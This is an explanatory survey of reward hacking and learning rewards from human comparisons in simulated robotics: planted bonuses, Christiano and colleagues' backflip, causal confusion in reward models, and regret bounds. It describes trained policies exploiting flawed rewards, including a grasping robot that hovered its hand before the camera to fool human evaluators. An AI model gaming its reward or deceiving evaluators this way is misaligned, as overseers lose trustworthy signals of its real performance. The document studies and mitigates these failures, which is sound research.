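Liu and colleagues also found that the original discriminator had too little training to recognise some unfamiliar situations, so policies still entered them. Training it longer improved worst-case results even with the older method. Their own policies did even better in the worst case and remained competitive on the ground-truth reward. However, their method still requires a guess for $r$, and they settled on 0.3 for traffic, a value at which the bound guarantees very little.

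A reference policy can also help to repair the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare attempts by a reference policy with attempts by a policy trained on the proxy. They use judgements of which attempt in each pair is better to learn a correction to add to the proxy. If the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse attempt rather than raise it for the better one, because most known cases of hacking involve too much reward for something bad. On a set of tasks from Pan and colleagues, this matched or outperformed learning a reward from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons. A program with access to the ground-truth reward supplied the judgements, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judgements.

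### Bonuses planted in Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah

Staying near a reference policy is a poor option when that policy is bad at the task. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to prevent hacking without one. They added a false bonus to the rewards of three standard simulated robots and excluded it from the ground-truth reward:

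| Robot | When it gets the bonus | Size of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | The arm's tip stays in one small region for 15 steps in a row | 50 points, once |
| Ant | Contact force is above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | The front tip is below a height of −0.23 and speed is above 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero |

The first bonus imitates a robot that holds down a button to tamper with its reward, and the other two imitate faulty sensors. The bonuses are very large. Ant gets at least 4,000 points a step from its bonus, compared with about 4.5 for staying upright and running at the required speed. HalfCheetah gets at least 230, compared with about 6 for its speed.

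The method checks suspicious experiences before the robot learns from them:

1. The robot first moves at random. A reward model learns to predict the reward from these movements, which almost never trigger the bonus.
2. Later, when a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates.
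3. The program runs both resulting policies in the simulator. It scores them with the current reward model and an estimate of the rewards that would follow.
4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the attempt.

When Reacher first holds the button, for instance, the copy that learns from that experience goes back to the button and neglects its target. The reward model doesn't predict a bonus at the button, so that copy scores lower. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the one trained without it.

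Opryshko and colleagues trained each robot with ten random seeds. TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, learned to pursue the bonuses. Adding the check made its ground-truth performance comparable to that of a version trained on the correct reward. Policies that stopped learning after the random movements did much worse. The check multiplied training time by 1.8 for Reacher, 3.0 for Ant and 4.2 for HalfCheetah.

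However, a simpler method worked about as well on these robots. It froze the reward model after the random movements and trained the policy on its predictions, without any checks. The study covered seven tasks, including four grid worlds, and this method matched training on the correct reward in five of them, including all three robot tasks. Most of the protection in those five tasks apparently came from using a reward model trained on data that didn't include the bonus. But one Ant policy exploited the frozen model's errors, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. The check clearly helped in one grid world, where the frozen model led to reward hacking.

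Opryshko and colleagues also compared their approach with penalizing departures from a reference policy, though only in the grid worlds. They looked for a penalty weight that would rank a good policy above both a hacking policy and the reference policy. In one grid world, no such weight existed for any seed, and in two others, one existed for at most 60% of seeds. But their reference policies came from an easier version of each task, and they ranked existing policies instead of training new ones with the penalty.

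The check can't catch a fault that is already in the reward model. If the model learns from a bicycle's early rides that every metre towards the goal earns a point, riding in circles will score well and pass the check. Opryshko and colleagues give a similar example of a racing boat that collects boosts instead of following the track, and they recommend careful reward shaping alongside their method.

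### The objection that researchers planted the faults

Pan and colleagues chose all nine proxies, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Researchers use deliberately wrong rewards so that they can vary the policy's capability while keeping the reward fixed, and measure the results against a known objective. Collections of accidental failures can't provide that comparison.

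Some of the planted faults are also more realistic than others. A traffic engineer might well use average speed to measure good traffic, but no designer would deliberately give HalfCheetah 230 points a step for lowering its front end. A broken sensor might cause such an error, but one that large should be easy to notice in a log of rewards. The experiments with the three robots are therefore better evidence about sudden, obvious errors than about small mistakes in a reward's weights.

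Researchers also choose the ground-truth reward. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues use the cost of treatment as the true objective, so a policy that protects the patient's health at greater expense counts as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use health as the ground truth and cost as the proxy. The traffic result is less open to dispute, since hardly anyone would want a car to stay on the on-ramp forever.

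A real designer who saw the stopped car would probably fix the reward. Knox and colleagues suspected that designers of self-driving rewards had removed obvious loopholes this way. But the fault appears only after someone trains a larger network on the traffic reward, so a designer who tested it on a small network would have seen the car merge and found nothing to fix.

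## A backflip learned from human comparisons

Most people can tell whether a robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the answers, and used its output as the reward. With this approach, called preference learning, they taught the one-legged robot Hopper to do backflips from about 900 answers.

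### The training loop

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward model's output.
2. A program cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as clips.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far.

The person therefore judges what the policy is doing now, and each answer changes the reward the policy trains on next. For simulated robots, the clips last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards the "can't tell" answers.

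### Turning choices into a reward

The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each observation and action. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sums of these numbers over the two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then assumed to be

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

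If the sums are 3 and 2, the predicted probability is $e^3/(e^3 + e^2)$, or about 0.73. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so 103 and 102 would give the same probability.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \ln \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. For a tie, both are one half. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. The second answer is more surprising, and it pushes the difference between the sums about 2.7 times as hard.

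A single comparison doesn't show which moment of the clip the person liked. But if the person keeps choosing clips in which the robot is upside down in mid-air, the network can predict those choices most easily by giving those moments a high reward.

People also press the wrong key or stop paying attention, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

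$$0.9\,\hat P(1 \succ 2) + 0.05.$$

For sums of 3 and 2 this gives about 0.71. The correction matters more when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 points and the person chooses the lower one, the loss is about 10 without the correction and 3 with it, so a single mistaken choice distorts the reward model less.

The comparisons can't determine the reward's overall level, because adding a point to every step raises both sums equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The researchers set the level by normalising the rewards to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If episodes varied in length, this choice would affect behaviour, as the survival bonus did in the walking benchmarks, but the researchers made every episode the same length.

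### Choosing which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, then put their outputs on the same scale and average them. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the person those the models disagree about most.

Suppose the three models give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred. The average is 0.5, but the predictions differ widely, so a person's answer will correct at least one of the models. If all three predict 0.5, they rate the clips as about equally good, and the program is unlikely to show that pair.

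This is a crude measure of how useful an answer would be, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Using clips instead of single frames was more clearly worthwhile, because the researchers would have needed many more single-frame comparisons to get the same results.

They also tried training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that the totals are hard to predict.

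### Eight robots with hidden rewards

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks that already had rewards, including Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. They hid the reward from the policy and used it only to score the results. People answered 700 queries for each task, which takes 35 to 58 minutes at the typical 3 to 5 seconds per query. The researchers also trained policies with 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

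With 700 answers, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the program, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model helps by rewarding behaviour that usually comes shortly before success, much as a shaping reward does. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. But the human results come from a single run per task, compared with five for the others, and one of the researchers gave the answers for Reacher and HalfCheetah.

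On Ant, training on human answers worked much better than training on the program's. The true reward included a bonus for staying upright, but people were instructed to choose the upright robot if only one was upright, and the faster one otherwise. Under this rule, speed can never make up for bad posture, whereas in a weighted sum it can if the robot is fast enough.

The researchers wrote that rule, so the result doesn't show that people noticed something the designers had missed. They were just as specific about Reacher, telling people that staying at a middling distance from the target was better than being near it for part of the clip and far away for the rest. These experiments show that people can pass on a rule by comparing clips, but they don't test how well people can teach something nobody has described to them.

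Christiano and colleagues also removed the benchmarks' penalties for large torques, because a viewer can't see torque in a video. This made the comparison fair, but it also exposes a limit of the method, since viewers won't mark down a gait that overloads the motors without looking odd.

They removed early episode endings because these reveal part of the task. A robot whose episode stops when it falls can learn to stay up even if nobody has told it that falling is bad. They replaced the early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the policy had to learn about that penalty from the comparisons, like everything else.

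### Two hours of writing against an hour of watching

The backflip task had no existing reward to hide. One or more of the researchers answered about 900 queries in less than an hour, and Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and flip again. Under the benchmark's usual rules, the episode would have ended as soon as the robot tilted by about 11 degrees. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. The clips compared in the queries add up to 45 minutes of video, so human feedback covered about 1% of what the robot did. The researchers also taught HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg, with 800 queries in under an hour.

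For comparison, OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. The last line of the function is:

```python
return backroll * (1.0 + .3 * height + .1 * vel_act + .05 * backslide)
```

The numbers in the robot's observation, `ob`, and action, `a`, have the meanings given in the Farama Foundation's documentation:

| Term | What it measures | How the function computes it |
|---|---|---|
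| `backroll` | How fast the torso is rotating backwards | `-ob[7]` |
| `height` | Height of the torso | `ob[0]` |
| `vel_act` | Torque times speed, added up over the three joints | `a[0]*ob[8] + a[1]*ob[9] + a[2]*ob[10]` |
| `backslide` | How fast the torso is moving backwards | `-ob[5]` |

The reward function multiplies all its other terms by backward rotation, so a robot that jumps without rotating gets no reward. The other terms increase the reward for rotating while high up, while the motors are working hard and while moving backwards.

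The robot trained on this function learned to backflip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant". OpenAI doesn't explain why, but several features of the function may account for this. Adding up the speed of rotation over time gives the total angle turned, so a full turn earns the same basic reward whether it is a clean flip or a clumsy tumble. Height adds only modestly to this, since a turn with the torso at 1.5 metres earns about 26% more than one at 0.5 metres. The motor term can be much larger. If all three joints move at 5 radians a second under full torque, it adds 1.5 to the bracket, while a height of 1.5 metres adds 0.45. The function therefore rewards thrashing, which most designers penalise. It also has no term for landing on the foot, whereas a person watching the clips can prefer a good landing without having thought of it beforehand.

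This comparison was informal, since the same team wrote the reward, answered the queries and judged the results, and tried each approach only once. Another hour of work might have improved the hand-written reward. Anyone can also read that reward and see what is missing, which is much harder with a neural network.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

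In a flat image, a hand anywhere on the line from the camera to the object appears in the same place. It looks larger when it is closer to the camera, but the difference is easy to miss without something to compare it with. The evaluators chose the clips that looked like a grasp, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. Hovering in the right place was presumably easier for the policy to learn than closing the fingers around the object.

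The allowance for random answers doesn't help with this kind of mistake. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but people watching from the same angle are likely to make the same mistake. More of their answers would only reinforce the high reward that the reward model gives to hovering.

OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. A second camera would probably have worked too, but both fixes depend on someone first noticing that the robot isn't holding anything.

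### Why the questions have to continue

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it, and the policies performed poorly. A program with access to the true reward made all 700 comparisons, so human error can't explain the result.

The early clips show a policy that has barely learned anything. A reward model trained on them may learn that lying on the floor is worse than standing, but the clips contain no evidence about running. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the clips didn't cover. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the reward model's estimates in these situations are guesses, and that training moves the policy toward situations where the estimates are too high.

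This gets worse as the policy explores more. Suppose the reward model correctly values a familiar behaviour at 2 points, but its estimates for unfamiliar behaviours, all really worth 0, have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy tries 10 unfamiliar behaviours, the highest estimate averages about 1.5, so the policy will usually keep the familiar behaviour. If it tries 100, the highest estimate averages about 2.5, so the policy will usually switch to a behaviour worth 0.

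While people are still comparing clips, they soon see the new behaviour and vote against it, which lowers its predicted reward. Once they stop, errors in the prediction go uncorrected. In the Atari game Pong, a policy trained without continuing feedback sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

Opryshko and colleagues' frozen reward models did much better on Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, but they had learned from the exact reward at every step of the early random movements, which is far more information than 700 comparisons. A more recent result is consistent with the 2017 one. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an older method that learns rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed. On a version of Hopper, the method's returns peaked midway through training and then declined steadily.

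### Getting more from each answer

Later methods tried to reduce the number of questions people had to answer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes, one of which was to have the robot explore before anyone answers a question, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show a variety of movements rather than aimless twitching, so they are easier to judge.

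The second change lets the policy reuse old experience. The 2017 method trained on fresh experience, partly because rewards calculated with an earlier reward model go out of date. PEBBLE stores all the robot's experience and recalculates every reward whenever the model changes. With 1,400 answers from a program, it matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not reach that level with up to 2,100 answers.

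The researchers also answered queries themselves, teaching Hopper a backflip with 50 and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Each task took at most an hour of their time. In another test, the two-legged robot Walker learned to walk on one leg under its hand-written reward, which gave this gait the maximum score. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) redesigned the interface for comparing behaviours instead of the training. Their program arranges the robot's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user picks two groups of clips and says which group is better. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the program turns that choice into eight preferences between pairs. Pairing every clip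 in one group with every clip in the other would give 40 preferences, but policies trained that way often got stuck.

The table lists behaviours that people taught with these methods and with the one in *LEMUR*:

| Behaviour | Method | Preferences | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper does repeated backflips | Christiano and colleagues | 900 | Under an hour |
| Hopper does a backflip | PEBBLE | 50 | At most an hour |
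| Hopper does a double backflip | Groupwise comparison | 1,032 | 34 minutes |
| HalfCheetah stands up | Groupwise comparison | 601 | About 35 minutes |
| Walker does the splits | Groupwise comparison | 616 | 40 minutes |
| HalfCheetah moves fast or calmly | *LEMUR* | 200 per teacher | Under 30 minutes each |

The researchers gave the feedback in every row and judged the results from videos, so the table doesn't show how quickly someone outside the team could teach the same behaviours. The counts also aren't equivalent, because eight preferences from one group comparison contain less information than eight separate judgements.

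Kompatscher and colleagues also tested both interfaces with ten reinforcement learning users, who spent 21 minutes with each one teaching Hopper to move forward. The users gave 87% more preferences on average when comparing groups than when comparing ordinary pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Policies trained with groups scored 1,043 on average and those trained with pairs scored 648, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's often-quoted 69% improvement comes from simulated users, which the researchers programmed to pick groups by their true rewards.

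### Questions that people can answer

People may be unable to answer the questions that are most informative in theory. PEBBLE usually selects pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50%, and many of these look equally good. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five people to compare the postures of a simulated four-legged robot with a target posture. When the two clips were about equally close to the target, people couldn't decide in roughly 60% of cases. Each answer took about 7 seconds, so with 60% undecided, a usable answer took more than 17 seconds on average.

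DAPPER trains a second network to predict which pairs people will be able to judge, and it favours those pairs. It also trains a new policy from scratch after each round of queries, because successive versions of one policy tend to move alike. In tests with simulated answers, it needed fewer queries than PEBBLE but required repeated training.

The five participants always answered correctly when the clips differed clearly. This is evidence against the assumption that people make errors at a constant rate even on obvious pairs, but a session of 105 questions is short, and people may get careless over 900.

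Evidence is mixed on whether selecting queries works better than choosing them at random. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 random queries, but only 563 or 413 with two selection methods. The method that took 563 became worse than random selection when the reward depended on many features. Adikari and colleagues found only a modest gain from selection and chose their pairs at random.

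Another way to need fewer answers is to use a better model of how people judge clips. Christiano and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry formula gives every moment equal weight and scores each one without regard to what came before. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its network processes each clip in order, lets earlier events affect later rewards and learns which moments matter most. On four sets of recorded Hopper and Walker movements with human comparisons, policies trained on its rewards scored 83.7 on average, compared with 62.4 for those trained on an ordinary reward model and 84.4 for those trained on the true reward. Most of the gain came from one Hopper dataset.

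### Whose answers the robot learns from

The people comparing clips may want different things. In *LEMUR*, one teacher wanted HalfCheetah to run fast and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement. If the two see the same pair of clips and always disagree, each clip gets half the answers. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers best by giving both clips the same total reward, so the combined reward contains no preference about speed. In tests with simulated teachers, a policy trained on pooled answers made no progress. Adikari and colleagues instead train a separate reward model for each teacher and a set of policies that balance the two rewards differently. With human answers, training on one teacher's preferences alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low crouch.

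Most robotics studies don't use human answers for their main results. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) attributes this to cost. Programs that answer from the true reward are a reasonable substitute in some tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with a program's answers across seven sets of recorded movements. But on one set of Walker recordings, the score fell from 108 to 91. A program that reads the true reward also can't be fooled by a hand in front of the camera, so tests with such programs miss that kind of failure.

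In some newer methods, an AI model makes the comparisons. In *LAPP* (Jian et al., 2025), a language model compares records of the robot's states and actions, and a four-legged robot learned backflips that hand-written rewards had failed to produce. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that takes images as input. This model often gives no preference between similar clips, so SPEAR predicts which pairs it will be able to judge. On six simulated manipulation tasks, SPEAR succeeded about 88% of the time, compared with 65% for an earlier method that also used a model's preferences. Part of that gain may come from a rough reward that the model writes to get training started. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), people still do the judging. A language model writes several reward functions, people give feedback on videos of the results, and the model uses that feedback to write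 the next set.

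## Learned rewards that fit the comparisons and still mislead

A reward model can correctly predict nearly every choice in a test and still produce a robot that fails at its task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this on three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their reward models correctly ranked 93–98% of pairs they had not seen in training, but policies trained on those models succeeded only 1–60% of the time.

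### A spoon behind the head

The first task was Reacher, in which an arm has to reach a target. The other two were feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm, both done by a robot arm. Each task already had a reward, which the researchers treated as the ground truth.

The comparisons came from an expert policy trained on the true reward, then run with 0% to 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. This gave 324 attempts, ranging from expert to random. A program compared all 52,326 pairs and always chose the attempt with the higher true return. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts.

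| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. For Reacher, it gave 45.0 to the policy trained on the learned reward and 3.4 to the one trained on the true reward. The failure therefore came from the reward, whereas Irpan's spinning Reacher was a failure of training.

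This Reacher also folded its arm and spun. The feeding robot tended to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

The high test accuracy is limited evidence that the network learned the task. If the six levels of randomness were equally common, about five in six pairs compared a more random attempt with a less random one. A network may be able to judge many of those pairs correctly without having learned the task.

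### Two features that move together

Suppose a reward model for Reacher receives two numbers, the tip's nearness to the target and the speed of the joints. The true reward is nearness alone, but in all the comparisons the two numbers happen to be equal. The model computes $a \times \text{nearness} + b \times \text{speed}$. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit the comparisons equally well, including $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$:

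| Behaviour | Nearness | Speed | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy attempt, in the comparisons | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good attempt, in the comparisons | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Holding the tip on the target | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Spinning away from the target | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The error in the weights is small, but nearness can't exceed 1, while speed can grow far beyond anything in the comparisons. The learned reward is highest for behaviour that separates the two features, so training leads to that behaviour. Weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights, wouldn't help. It would divide the weight equally between the two features, since $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2 + 0^2$.

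In the real Reacher data, speed and reward were only slightly correlated. The reward model learned to give slightly more reward for higher speed, and the spinning arm moved fast enough for this to raise its predicted reward noticeably.

The feeding robot's reward model misused a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Most attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the two positions rather than a smaller absolute difference. In simplified form, a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth scores −20 under both versions. A spoon 20 cm behind the mouth should also score −20, but the signed version gives it +20.

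Another way to separate such features is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the comparisons. The reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when the researchers swapped the colours. A model that worked from images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually favoured the wrong cube.

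Their method adds a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison. It splits the network's description of an attempt into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, then trains the matching part to explain the choice. When they trained on two tasks together, one with a larger red cube and one with a larger blue cube, accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours was 82% with reasons and 60% without. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it was 78%. A program supplied both the choices and the reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with reasons people give.

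### More data, more noise and larger networks

Tien and colleagues repeated their experiment with fewer comparisons. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on the learned rewards:

| Comparisons | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 5% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 10% | 60% | 1.3% |

More data helped a lot with feeding but hardly at all with the other two tasks. HalfCheetah was easier. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward scored the two policies about equally, and with 52,326 it correctly favoured the better one. The remaining failures on HalfCheetah came from training.

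Irrelevant features made performance on Reacher much worse. Eight of the 13 numbers its reward model received, such as joint angles and joint speeds, did not affect the true reward. Performance fell almost in proportion to how many of these eight the researchers left in. Removing irrelevant features didn't help on the feeding task, where the main mistake involved the spoon's distance from the mouth.

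Noisy answers and larger networks had a more deceptive effect. The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance from Gleave and colleagues that is 0 for equivalent rewards. They measured it once on data like the comparisons and once on the situations that policies reached in training:

| Reward model | Distance on data like the comparisons | Distance on situations reached in training |
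|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Exact answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the noisy answers each gave a reward that looked better on the comparisons but led to worse policies. The simulated person chose the worse attempt in under 3% of pairs, so the noise was mild. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

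Hiding relevant information from the reward model did the most damage. When the feeding robot's reward model could no longer observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the size of the drop depends on the set-up. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

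In the itch-scratching task, the reward model received all the relevant inputs but did not learn to combine them. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. But someone has to write the test for a scratch, which is much of the work that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

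Two other repairs failed. One penalized the policy for straying from the comparison data, as measured by a discriminator. This made performance worse, apparently because the policy also learned to exploit the discriminator's errors. The discriminator wasn't updated while the policy trained, so its errors remained.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. After each of 50 rounds, the program compared ten new attempts with one another and with the old ones. The learned reward's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano and colleagues' result on Reacher, where training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Their comparisons used short clips instead of whole attempts, which may have made it easier to identify what earned the reward. Tien and colleagues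 call their test preliminary.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Some uncertainty about the reward would remain even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards would produce exactly the same data and which differences between them affect the best policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, add the case of a constant bonus. Both analyses treat the answers as following the assumed formula exactly.

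| What stays undetermined | When | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for events that can't happen | Always | None, unless the physics changes |
| Potential-based shaping | People compare only whole attempts | None |
| The overall scale of the reward | People never make mistakes | None |
| A constant added to every step | Both clips are always the same length | None if all episodes are equally long, but otherwise it can reverse the goal |
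| The relative sizes of rewards | People never make mistakes | Can change it, for instance when outcomes are random |

A constant added to the learned reward at every step acts like the survival bonus in the walking benchmarks. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points higher at every step, the robot gains 1 point per step instead and scores highest by never reaching the goal.

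Mistakes improve the data in the last row because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger, so the size of the difference can be estimated from the rate of mistakes. Another example from Knox and colleagues shows why size matters. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one loses 10 points half the time and wins some amount the other half. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11 points, but worse if it is worth 9. A person who never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their rankings don't show which action is better.

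If people sometimes make mistakes, their answers can in principle identify the reward, but only after many comparisons. According to the formula, a person would choose safety over a 9-point win about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over an 11-point win about once in 60,000. Real people press the wrong key far more often than that. Asking them to choose between the safe action and the gamble itself would be more practical. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between such gambles determine the reward up to differences that don't affect the best policy.

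### How a small error becomes a large one

Reward models learn from limited data, so they always contain some error. In 2025, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one.

Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows some odd behaviour, and the reward model wrongly scores that clip above all the others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a clip, so the model can still be 99.8% accurate. But a policy trained on that model will show the odd behaviour all the time.

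More generally, let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the learned reward and $\pi^*$ the best under the true one. Let $e(\pi)$ be the average error of the learned reward in the situations policy $\pi$ encounters, and let $J$ be the average true reward per step. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le e(\pi^*) + e(\hat\pi).$$

The regret can reach this limit if the learned reward underrates the best policy and overrates the policy trained on it. If the average error on the training data is $\epsilon$, then $e(\pi) \le C_\pi\,\epsilon$, where $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio of how often the policy does something to how often it appears in the data. For the odd behaviour, that ratio is 1,000. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a related bound and notes that its coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even when the rewards are bounded.

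If every possible action in every situation makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, the regret is guaranteed to be at most $2\epsilon/p$. This bound is of little use for a robot. The ball-bouncing arm's state space had $10^{20}$ cells even at a coarse resolution, so $p$ could be at most $10^{-20}$.

A less demanding option is a pessimistic reward model, which gives low scores where the data leave the true reward uncertain. If the learned reward never exceeds the true one, it can't overestimate the trained policy's reward, and the bound shrinks to $e(\pi^*)$. The data then need to cover only one good policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a result of this kind for language models, assuming that the reward model can represent the true reward.

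*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) has a small example in which pessimism makes the difference. There are four actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of their features:

| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

People compare A with B hundreds of times, but B with C only once, with a 27% chance of wrongly choosing B. If they do, the best-fitting reward gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy is likely to choose A or B, which scores at least a point less than D. Comparing A with B more often doesn't help, because both have the first feature. A pessimistic estimate discounts that feature because its weight rests on a single answer. It can still lead the policy to D, because A and B differ only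 in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them give a good estimate of that feature's weight.

### Two turns in one jump

So far the answers have followed the assumed formula, but people may not judge clips by adding up a score for each moment. Kim and colleagues used Preference Transformer, a reward model that lets earlier events affect later rewards, to train Hopper to do a double backflip. They answered 300 comparisons, 100 at a time, every 10,000 steps. Hopper failed to learn the double backflip with an ordinary reward model. Kim and colleagues explain that the reward must depend on how many turns the robot has already made.

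When the model was tested on recorded attempts by an Ant to cross a maze, policies trained on its rewards averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for an ordinary reward model and 59 for the true reward. On tasks in which an arm lifted a cube or moved a can, the gain over the ordinary model was only about 2 points. History probably matters more in the maze because judging a short clip of an Ant depends heavily on which way it is heading and whether it has flipped over.

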